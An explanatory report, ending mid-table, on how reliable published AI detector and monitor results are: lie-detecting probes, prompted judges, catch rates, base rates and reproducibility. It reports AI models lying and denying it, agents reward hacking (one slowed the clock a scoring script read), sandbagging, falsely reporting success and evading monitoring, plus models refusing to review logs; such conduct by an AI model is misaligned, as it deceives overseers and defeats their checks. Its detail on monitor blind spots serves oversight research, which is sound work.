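# How far safety decisions can rely on published AI detector results

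## What detectors do and how their results reach safety decisions

An AI detector is any method that scores a piece of AI activity for a particular property. The activity may be a user's request, a model's answer, or the record of a long task an AI agent carried out with software tools. The property may be a lie, a harmful request, an act of sabotage, a false statement, or machine authorship. Developers use some detectors to test models before release and run others, usually called monitors, on live systems. To judge how well detectors work, developers and regulators rely partly on figures that researchers publish.

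*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a lie detector that caught 96% of the lies in a role-playing test while set to flag only 1% of harmless answers. A lab that reads such a paper has to decide whether to rely on the detector. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt the method at the UK's AI Security Institute. They could match the published figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, in the step that sets the score above which an answer counts as a lie. Once they corrected that step, the detector caught 73.2% of the lies.

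### The main kinds of detector

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such a probe should flag a request for instructions on breaking into a database, but not a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. In the simplest design, the probe takes the activations for each word or word fragment at one middle layer of the model, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and averages the sums over the whole prompt. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene. Training finds the weights that best separate prompts labeled "attack" from prompts labeled "harmless".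 Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that it adds less than a ten-thousandth of what a language-model classifier adds.

A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to assess something. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro transcripts of other models' conversations, including the reasoning those models wrote before answering, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how confident it was that the model had lied. A rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. One of the tested models had learned to assume that its user was a woman and to deny making that assumption. When asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing, then answered that it had no information about it. A judge that can read this reasoning can easily detect the lie.

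Judges need no training data, but a developer has to pay for a second large model to read everything and trust that model. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI Deception Team, 2026) describes a judge the team built that gave accurate verdicts on nearly all transcripts but called its own transcripts safe when they contained help with bioweapons. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, favours probes partly because a probe has no goals that another model could appeal to. The team also acknowledges that a probe may pick up the wrong pattern in the activations and then fail on unfamiliar material.

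Fine-tuned classifiers, such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, are language models that developers have trained further on labelled examples for one sorting job. Such a model takes in a conversation and outputs a verdict, and the probability it assigns to the verdict word serves as its score. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), with false alarms capped at 10%, Llama Guard 4 caught 83% of cases in which a user had split a harmful job into smaller steps. It caught 49% of injection cases, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model processes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform a model that reasons directly from a written policy.

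Live systems tend to combine these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes fast classifiers, some of which use activations, that scan conversations for biology and cybersecurity content and pass what they flag to a slower language model, which decides whether to block the response. Kramár and colleagues found that sending a probe's 8% least certain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A published figure for one detector may therefore describe only one stage of the system a lab would run.

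### How researchers measure performance

Suppose a researcher tests a lie detector on 200 answers, 40 of them lies and 160 honest. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Honest answers | 8 | 152 | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The true positive rate (TPR), which many papers call recall, is the share of real cases, such as lies, that the detector flags. If it flags 36 of 40 lies, its TPR is 90%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 8 of 160, its FPR is 5%. Lowering the detector's threshold raises both rates, so either rate means little without the other.

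Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies classified correctly (90%) and the share of honest answers classified correctly (95%), which gives 0.925. Guessing scores 0.5. Researchers often prefer balanced accuracy to plain accuracy, the share of all 200 answers that the detector gets right, because plain accuracy can be high even for a useless detector when one class is much larger. A detector that never flagged anything would get 80% of these answers right, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5.

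The base rate is how common real cases are in the material, here 40 in 200, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 36 of 44, or 82%. A reviewer who opens the flagged answers one by one will notice precision first. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. If lies were rarer and both error rates stayed the same, a larger share of the flagged answers would be false alarms. Precision can also vary widely within one tool. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) measured a classifier that sorts reports of AI incidents by type, and found precision ranging from 93% for one category to 13% for another.

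Calculating AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, requires the detector's raw scores because it measures how well the detector ranks cases before anyone picks a threshold. Pairing each of the 40 lies with each of the 160 honest answers gives 6,400 pairs. AUROC is the share in which the lie has the higher score, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. According to the table, the detector flagged the lie and passed the honest answer in 5,472 pairs, and did the reverse in 32. In the other 896, both answers fell on the same side of the threshold, so the table doesn't show which scored higher. The AUROC could therefore be anywhere from 0.855 to 0.995.

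Inferring a catch rate from a high AUROC is just as hard. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 56.8% of the deceptive cases at a 2% FPR.

All these figures carry sampling error, the variation that comes from which cases happen to be in the test. The 90% in the example rests on 40 lies. Another 40 from the same source would give a somewhat different rate, and the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is about five percentage points. A rival detector that caught one more lie would score 92.5%, but that difference is too small to be a reason to prefer it. Only the real cases count towards the TPR, so even a large test can measure it imprecisely if few of its cases are real. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) reports standard errors of three to seven percentage points for a safety classifier's recall, even with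 300 labels.

### Three separate questions about a result

A larger sample reduces sampling error but would not have exposed the faulty threshold in the lie-detection code. To find that fault, someone has to check whether the result holds when the work is repeated, and there is more than one way to repeat it.

A result is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the original authors' own materials, such as their code. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) quotes this definition from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists.

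*Does an independent attempt give it?* The ACM's word for this is replicability: the new group develops its materials from scratch.

A detector generalises if its results hold for other models, other kinds of lie, and users who behave differently from those in the test.

Terms vary between fields. *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026), on AI in healthcare, treats all three levels as types of reproducibility: technical, statistical and conceptual. The distinctions matter more than the names, because a detector can pass on one count and fail on another, as the lie-detecting probe did. Cooney and colleagues reproduced the published 96% with the threshold step as released. When they set the threshold as the paper described it, they got 73.2%, so an independent attempt from the description failed. They then tried the same kind of probe in new conditions. Its median balanced accuracy was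 0.85 on models that researchers had instructed to lie, but 0.52, close to guessing, on models that had acquired a hidden behaviour through training and denied it when asked. The training may not be the whole cause, since the probe also did no better than chance on a model that had only been instructed to hide what it knew about the user's gender.

Rerunning someone's code is therefore weak evidence that a detector works, since it repeats any mistake in the code. But *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) treats reproducibility as a necessary precursor to replicability, and the probe example suggests why. Without the released code, Cooney and colleagues would have had two conflicting numbers and no explanation for the difference.

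Some attempts fit none of the definitions neatly. A detector that uses a commercial language model as its judge may change whenever the company updates the model, so a later team may be unable to run exactly the same experiment even with the original prompts. A result can also be stable without being general. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of privacy-protecting training methods, scores the two separately. Averaging five independent runs gives a more reliable result than a single run, but five runs on one dataset reveal little about results on another.

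### Decisions that use the figures

Detector results are most routinely used to choose between detectors. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points, kept the version that did best on one set of data, and compared these versions on another. They combined the errors into a single figure in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighed ten times as much as a missed attack. Their selected probe scored 2.64%. A close variant scored slightly better, at 2.50%, but they passed it over because its error bars were much wider. The selected probe beat a design found by automated search in only 51% of resampled comparisons, but it beat a plain linear probe, which scored 6.18%, in all of them. The comparison ruled out the linear probe without establishing which of the leading designs was best. Even so, the findings informed the probes that Google now runs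 in Gemini. Outside researchers often have to guess what labs base such choices on. The FAR.AI team has asked labs to disclose whether speed, accuracy or the false positive rate matters most to them.

A developer also needs the figures to set a budget for human review. At the rates in the table above, 20,000 answers would produce 4,400 flags, 800 of them on honest answers, and the developer would have to decide how many to review. OpenAI may send accounts that cross defined risk thresholds to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer, and may then suspend or ban them. False alarms can disrupt users' work even when no reviewer is involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the model's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

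OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 summarises an internal safeguards report that informed the company's decision to make the models generally available. The published figures include an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, as they attempted tasks modelled on novel biological threats. Recall does not measure how much legitimate research the same safeguards would block. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra through the same process a few months later, with more at stake because the company had rated it as its first model with critical cyberattack capabilities.

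The most demanding use of detector results is to argue to a regulator that a risk is low. Cooney and colleagues sketch how a lie detector could support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% probability" that a model believes it has a goal of escaping its developer's control. The argument depends on the detector's miss rate, which is one minus the TPR, and on the assumption that this rate will be the same in real use as in the test.

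When a detector raises no flag, the remaining probability that the model is lying depends heavily on the detector's miss rate. Suppose a lab initially puts the chance that a model is lying about such a goal at 10%. It questions the model once, and a detector with a 1% FPR raises no flag. If the detector catches 96% of lies, the remaining probability is (0.10 × 0.04) ÷ (0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.99), or about 0.4%. If it catches 73.2%, the probability is about 2.9%, more than six times as high. If it does no better than chance, the probability stays at 10%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims of this sort, although they may be useful alongside other auditing tools.

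Labs and regulators get detector figures from a research system that rewards new methods and high scores. The people who invent a detector usually also choose the test data, the threshold, the rival methods and the measure reported in the abstract, and they can make some of those choices after seeing the results. A detector that does badly may never be published. Researchers are also more likely to miss errors that raise a score, because a low score prompts them to look for bugs while a high one looks like success. All of this pushes published figures upwards even when everyone is honest, so a lab that takes the published figure as its best guess will tend to expect too much of the detector.

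## Thresholds, false alarms and rare events

Even a figure free of all these biases can mislead a lab. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a monitor has to run at one. AUROC also doesn't reflect how common real cases are, and many of the events that worry AI developers are rare. Before using a published result, a lab has to work out how many real cases the detector would catch at the threshold it would use, and how many harmless cases people would have to read to find them.

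### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor reads N transcripts, the records of what AI agents did, and a share b of them are bad. The monitor flags N × b × TPR bad transcripts and N × (1 − b) × FPR harmless ones. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × TPR) ÷ (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

Suppose a monitor with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% checks one million transcripts, 100 of which are bad. It catches 95 of the bad transcripts and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags are correct, a precision of 0.94%, so a reviewer would open about 105 false alarms for each bad transcript found.

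For half its flags to be correct, the monitor could raise only 95 false alarms among the 999,900 harmless transcripts. That requires an FPR of about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the original 1%. A better TPR would hardly help, because even if the monitor caught all 100 bad transcripts, its precision at a 1% FPR would be only 0.99%.

The same monitor does far better where bad transcripts are common:

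| Share of transcripts that are bad | Real flags per million | False flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |

Test sets tend to resemble the top row of the table because researchers need plenty of real cases to measure a TPR, but live traffic can resemble any row. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, with severe misrepresentation of success about as common. A 1% FPR may be workable at that rate, but deliberate sabotage may be much rarer.

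The base rate also depends on which model the lab monitors. On the pressured tasks in *AgentDecept*, an automated judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's. A monitor with a 95% TPR and a 1% FPR would have a precision of 97% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% on GPT-6 Astra. As developers make models more honest, each alarm becomes less likely to be correct, even if the detector stays the same.

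A monitor with a precision under 1% can still be useful. In the million-transcript example, reviewers could find 95 of the 100 bad transcripts by reading about 10,000 instead of all of them. A lab could also pass the flagged transcripts to a second detector. If that detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 real flags and 100 false ones would remain, and precision would rise to 47%. Independence is a generous assumption, since a harmless transcript that triggers one detector may well trigger the other. The precision a lab needs also depends on how it responds to an alarm. At 1% precision, it can reasonably have another model reread the transcript, but it can't reasonably suspend the user.

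### How a high AUROC can go with a low catch rate

The precision formula needs a TPR and an FPR from the same threshold, and an AUROC provides neither. In *AgentDecept*, agents carried out everyday jobs such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and some of them falsely reported success. The researchers replayed the records through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect these false claims. The probe scored each word fragment the agent had written, and the highest score was used for the whole run.

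The probe with an AUROC of 0.979 was tested on 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. It detected all 37 at the 5% false positive rate (FPR) setting, but only 56.8% of them at the 2% setting and 18.9% at the 1% setting. A combined detector, which also looked for concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and detected 35.9% of deceptive runs at the 2% setting.

Both facts about the first probe can hold because AUROC gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%, while a monitor that has to run at 1% uses only the first hundredth of that range. Subtracting the AUROC from 1 gives the average share of harmless runs that outscore a deceptive run. Here that share is 2.1%, or about six of the 295. A deceptive run that ranks below six harmless runs barely lowers the AUROC, but the probe misses it at a threshold that only 1% of harmless runs, about three, exceed. The probe would catch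 the same run if the threshold were lowered until 5% of harmless runs exceeded it.

An AUROC of 0.979 is compatible with almost any catch rate at a 1% FPR. If 2.1% of harmless runs outscored every deceptive one, the probe would catch no deceptive runs at that threshold. If the probe ranked nearly all the deceptive runs first and a few of them last, it could catch almost 99%.

The explanation above counts false alarms per run, but the researchers set their thresholds per turn, so that 1%, 2% or 5% of neutral turns would set off the probe. Runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms struck turns independently, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in 28% of honest 16-turn runs. They probably cluster in a few runs, which would make that share lower. If the AUROC compares whole runs, as the case counts suggest, no more than about 5% of honest runs can have crossed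 the 2% threshold. Each honest run that crossed it outscored the 43% of deceptive runs that the probe missed, and a larger share would have pulled the AUROC below the published figure. A team planning its review work would want the rate per run, which the published results table doesn't give. The catch rates are also rough because they are based on few runs. The 18.9% rate, for example, is seven runs out of 37.

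### Reviewing agent transcripts in bulk

METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, had to pick a threshold for monitors it uses in its evaluations. To test them, METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, and its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 by hand. They looked mainly for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a task in an unintended way, and sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. For example, METR asked one agent to speed up a program, and the agent hacked the task by slowing down the clock that the scoring script would read.

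The monitors METR tested were prompted judges that rated each transcript from 0 to 10. The best reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate (FPR), the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR used 5% because that was roughly the load its researchers could handle during an evaluation. Review capacity is a sensible basis for choosing a threshold, but the right threshold then depends on the number of transcripts. On a million transcripts, a 5% FPR means about 50,000 false alarms. METR saw a lot of room for improvement where a team can accept very few false alarms.

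This dataset also cannot be used to estimate a detector's precision under realistic conditions. Of the reviewed transcripts, 62% showed some behaviour of interest, largely because METR had searched for such cases and instructed models to produce more. METR warns that the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful base rate.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, reran the tests in October 2026 with large-scale use in mind. They tested two models from the original study (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). They also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to assess the logs. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but stayed close to METR's wording to keep the comparison fair. A catch rate doesn't measure whether a model will do the task, so a lab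 has to check for refusals separately.

At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure has barely changed since METR's test. The apparent gain on reward hacking may be partly noise, because METR had so few labelled examples that the AUROC of one of its monitors could have been anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

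Hall and Thompson found that trying to catch more of the real problems left them with more false alarms to review. A news summary, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. If those figures come from the setting with a 5% false-positive rate, they imply that 3% to 4% of the transcripts were bad. If only 100 in a million transcripts were bad, the same setting would produce about 50,000 false alarms and fewer than 100 catches.

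They concluded that the models they could test were not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of bad behaviour, but were extremely useful for estimating how common it is. The second job is easier because errors can cancel out in a total. The share of transcripts that a monitor flags is b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR, so a team that knows both error rates can solve for the base rate:

b = (share flagged − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

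Suppose a monitor with an 80% TPR and a 5% FPR flags 650 of 10,000 transcripts. The estimated share of bad transcripts is (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), which is 2%, or 200 transcripts. The monitor has caught 160 of them, but the team can estimate the share without knowing which of the 650 flags are correct.

Estimating prevalence this way is also unreliable for rare events. If the true FPR were 5.5%, the same 650 flags would imply a base rate of 1.3%. If only 0.01% of transcripts were bad, they would raise the flagged share from 5% to 5.0075%, a difference far smaller than the effect of even a tiny error in the assumed FPR. Hall and Thompson's favourable verdict on prevalence is therefore convincing for behaviour as common as Zhang measured in coding sessions, but much less so for behaviour a hundred times rarer.

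A detector with almost no false alarms makes it simpler to estimate how common AI writing is. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran the commercial detector GPTZero on essays from 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. Three of the six admissions cycles came before ChatGPT, so the researchers could check for false alarms on essays from similar applicants answering mostly the same questions. GPTZero flagged almost nothing from those years. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. Because GPTZero raised almost no false alarms but could still miss AI-written essays, Isley and colleagues treat their figure as a likely underestimate.

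### Text detectors under a cap on false alarms

Text detection also provides the best evidence that a detector can work at a very low FPR. A university that acts on a flag is accusing a particular student, so it may want to limit the rate of false accusations before it considers misses. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) set a "policy cap", the highest FPR they would accept. They adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compared how much AI-written text each one then missed. The cap makes detectors with different scoring scales comparable, because a score of 0.7 from one company's tool need not mean the same as 0.7 from another's.

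Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: novel excerpts, news articles, blogs, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four language models each wrote a matching set of 1,992. They ran three commercial detectors and an older open-source one, built on the RoBERTa model, on all the passages. The ranges below run from the easiest of the four writing models to detect to the hardest.

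| Detector | AI passages missed at a 0.5% cap | AI passages missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.8–23% | 0.4–14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 99.7–99.9% | 99.5–99.8% |

Only Pangram met the 0.5% cap and still caught nearly all the AI text. The jump in GPTZero's row comes from the way it scores text. Its FPR stayed at 0.71% whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, which suggests that about 14 human passages had scores at or near the maximum. The available thresholds either produced all of these false alarms or flagged nothing. Yet GPTZero's AUROC was at least 0.96 for every type of text and every writing model. METR found that its monitors also rarely gave a transcript any score between 0 and 10, so a lab may find that no threshold gives the false alarm rate it needs.

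Jabarian and Imas declared no financial interest in the results, so this counts as an outside test, but the capped figures are somewhat flattering. They set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the misses, and 0.5% of the 1,992 human passages is only ten. Pangram still did well in a less favourable comparison, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 for every kind of text. It flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones. However, an overall cap can obscure higher error rates on particular kinds of text. On human-written restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's FPR was 2.5%, five times the cap.

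Later tests mostly support the low false-alarm rate. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) reports the largest. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-written, and the general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a written prompt, flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. One of the twelve authors works for Pangram's maker. The team also excluded texts whose human authorship it doubted, which made the labels more reliable but probably made the test easier.

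*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) also found no false alarms from Pangram or GPTZero, but it tested only 200 human texts. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would have about a 13% chance of raising no false alarms on that many texts.

Recent text is harder to judge because AI may have written some of it. When Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new articles that Pangram had labelled human, Desai and colleagues could not tell which detector was right. Detectors have disagreed more often on newspaper articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. The two tools disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of those cases Pangram had labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human. So many disagreements would be very hard to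 explain if both detectors had performed as they did on Jabarian and Imas's passages.

The evidence on misses is even weaker when writers try to escape detection. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites text to look human, and Pangram still missed no more than 5% in any category. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested Pangram on academic writing, where its high scores for AI text largely disappeared after similar rewriting. A university could reasonably trust Pangram's low FPR on ordinary English prose but still have little idea how many students it would miss if they tried to evade detection.

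### What a paper has to report

A lab can use a detector result only if the paper gives the true positive rate (TPR) at a stated false positive rate (FPR) low enough for the lab's volume. At a million transcripts a day, a team that can review 200 false alarms a day needs an FPR of about 0.02%. A TPR measured at a 5% FPR is almost no use to that team, and METR's 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts would be too few to measure an FPR as low as 0.02%. The paper should also report whether false alarms are counted per turn, per transcript or per user, and how many real and harmless cases each rate is based on.

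Detector results also depend on the rule used to set the threshold. Researchers may use a company's default, fix an FPR in advance, or choose the point where the TPR exceeds the FPR by the most. The last rule is popular, but it gives a one-point rise in the FPR the same weight as a one-point fall in the TPR, which is poorly suited to rare events. In the million-transcript example, one more point of TPR catches one more bad transcript, while one more point of FPR adds 9,999 false alarms. A mistake in setting the threshold inflated the catch rate of the lie-detection probe that Cooney and colleagues rebuilt.

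The third item is the data the researchers used to set the threshold. If they used the test cases themselves, the reported rates partly reflect fitting the threshold to those cases. If they used separate harmless material, a lab needs to know how closely it resembles the lab's own traffic, because the FPR can change a great deal while the AUROC hardly changes. A threshold that flags 0.01% of harmless chat answers might flag 0.1% of harmless coding sessions. That would mean 100 false alarms per million chat answers and 1,000 per million coding sessions.

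## Whether published results can be reproduced

A paper can report a catch rate at a suitably low false positive rate (FPR) and still have both numbers wrong. Checking them requires repeating the work. Most of the evidence on how often results can be reproduced comes from machine learning in general rather than from detectors. Studies also define success differently, and the definition greatly affects the success rate they report.

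### Repeating papers by hand

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff tried to implement 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large improvements he required only the right order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speedup was enough to confirm a claimed 700-fold one. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%.

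*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) cites the same study as showing that the rate rises to 85% when the original authors help. Raff wrote to the original authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, which gives the 85%, and only one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies probably helped, but authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. Raff also seems to have asked about the harder cases, since he reproduced 46% of these 50 papers and 68% of the other 205.

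He worked alone, often on well-known methods that he wanted for his own software library. He also excluded any paper if he had seen its code before succeeding, which may have removed some failures from the count. His failures came more often from a step or setting that the paper had left out or described ambiguously, and he rarely suspected a false result. One paper took him four and a half years of occasional work, so it would have counted as a failure in a study with a deadline.

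In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce highly cited AI articles from 2012, 2014 and 2016, with a limit of 40 hours per article. They chose 30 and dropped eight that needed data or hardware they could not get. With the original code and data, they fully or partly reproduced six articles out of seven. With the data alone, they managed five out of 15, and half of the ten failures produced no result to compare with the original. One article counted as a partial success although the team completed only eight of its 68 experiments and got a consistent result in one.

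For *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. They estimate that the share of papers that can be reproduced rose from 28% to 64% over the same period, but they did not rerun any of them. They multiplied the 64% of papers with code and data by Gundersen and colleagues' 86% success rate, and added the 27% with data alone multiplied by 33%. The 86% rate comes from six successes in seven articles, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 49% to 97%, and the seven were famous articles from around a decade earlier.

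The rise in sharing may have ended. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that the proportion of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five conferences they examined, three of which Coakley and colleagues also covered.

### Data leakage

An exact rerun will repeat any data leakage, a common mistake in which the way researchers collect, prepare or split their data gives a model clues it would not have in real use. Leakage usually makes the model look better than it is.

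Suppose a team is building a detector for harmful requests. It has few examples, so it asks a language model to reword each one several times, then splits the collection at random into training and test sets. Of the 100 harmful requests in the test set, 60 are rewordings of requests that the detector saw in training. The detector catches all 60 of these and 20 of the 40 new ones. The team reports a true positive rate (TPR) of 80%, but the TPR on new requests is 50%. Anyone who reruns the team's code on its data will also get 80%. The team could have avoided the problem by splitting the original requests before rewording them, which would have kept all versions of a request in the same set.

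Lie detectors can have a different kind of leak. If every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie, and every honest answer follows an instruction to be honest, a detector that reads the whole conversation can score perfectly by recognising the instruction alone. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes the same kind of leak in a medical model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

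Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews that found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They regard this count as a lower bound because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The count can't be turned into a failure rate because the reviews are not a representative sample. The reviews also cover sciences that use machine learning as a tool, such as medicine and political science, so they provide no estimate for detector research.

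Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies that predict civil wars. Some, published in top political science journals, had claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Leakage undermined every such claim in their review, and once they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better.

### Repeating papers with AI agents

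By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to reproduce results, since agents can attempt far more papers than one person can. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents each attempt the same 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, for 400 runs. For each paper they chose one target number in advance, such as 79.42% accuracy at classifying satellite images. The target came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's central claim. An agent succeeded if it ran the experiment itself and came within a set tolerance of the target, which a separate language model judged from the logs and outputs. The agents claimed 128 successes, and the judge confirmed 73, or 18% of the runs.

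Success in reproducing a paper depended heavily on what its authors had released. The best agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% of those without a trained model, and 12% of those without code.

Another language model read the records and assigned each run an outcome:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Matched the target | 72 |
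| Ran the right experiment but missed the target | 76 |
| Wrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file or model | 38 |
| Failed before producing a number | 31 |
| Could not install or build the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the code | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

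(One confirmed success appears under "wrong released file or model", which is why the first row has 72 runs instead of 73.)

Only the 148 runs in the first two rows are a fair test of the papers, and about half of them matched. The 76 misses are hard to interpret because training a model involves random choices, so two correct runs can give different numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human attempts on the same computers to show how much variation to expect. The agents themselves caused many of the other failures. On average, failed runs used 29% of their available computing time. The agents were also not the best of their time, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money.

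The success rate was lower still for PaperDoctor, a system that gives authors feedback on drafts and reruns some of their experiments. In *PaperDoctor*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested it on ten papers that ICML, another leading conference, had selected as orals or spotlights. The system drew up 167 plans for reproducing particular numbers. It ran a command for 132 of them and matched the reported number in 19 of those, or 14%. A language model decided case by case whether a result was close enough, based on the type of measure and how much it usually varies.

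The other 113 plans cannot all be counted as false numbers, because PaperDoctor grades partial matches separately and counts crashes and wrong numbers together as errors. All 132 plans came from ten papers, so one faulty set of code could account for many failures. Across all 40 papers in the study, the pass rate was 11% for reruns that involved training a model, 39% for those that only ran an existing model, and 49% for those that repeated a data analysis.

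Lin and colleagues also tested ten papers written by AI. Most of the plans for these papers never ran, but 13 of the 18 that did run matched. This probably doesn't mean that AI-written papers are more reliable than the ones ICML singled out, and Lin and colleagues warn against using pass rates to rank quality.

### Faulty papers, faulty agents and missing details

Competent people can separate these explanations by trying to reproduce the same results. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, did this for 1,463 reported numbers from 36 ICML 2026 spotlight papers. Five people, working on separate servers, could use coding agents but had to inspect the code and settings that produced each number. They matched 70.3% of the numbers. For another 12.5%, the code ran but the results did not match. A further 12.7% failed because of missing files, software conflicts or broken code, and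 4.4% needed computing power or access that the team lacked.

Among the results that could be run, 85% of the numbers matched. PaperDoctor matched only 14% of the numbers it reran from papers of similar standing, so most of its failures were probably due more to the agent, or to how it judged a match, than to false results.

Wang and colleagues used a fairly generous test of success. They calculated a range from the spread of the five reruns that should contain a sixth rerun 95% of the time, and accepted the published number if it fell inside. The range extends about three standard deviations either side of the average, and always at least 1% of the average. If five reruns of a detector gave an average TPR of 80% with a standard deviation of two points, any published figure from about 74% to 86% would pass. A detector at the bottom of that range misses 26% of real cases and one at the top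 misses 14%, a difference that would matter to a lab.

The rates from these five studies are therefore not comparable:

| Study | Attempt | Test of success | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
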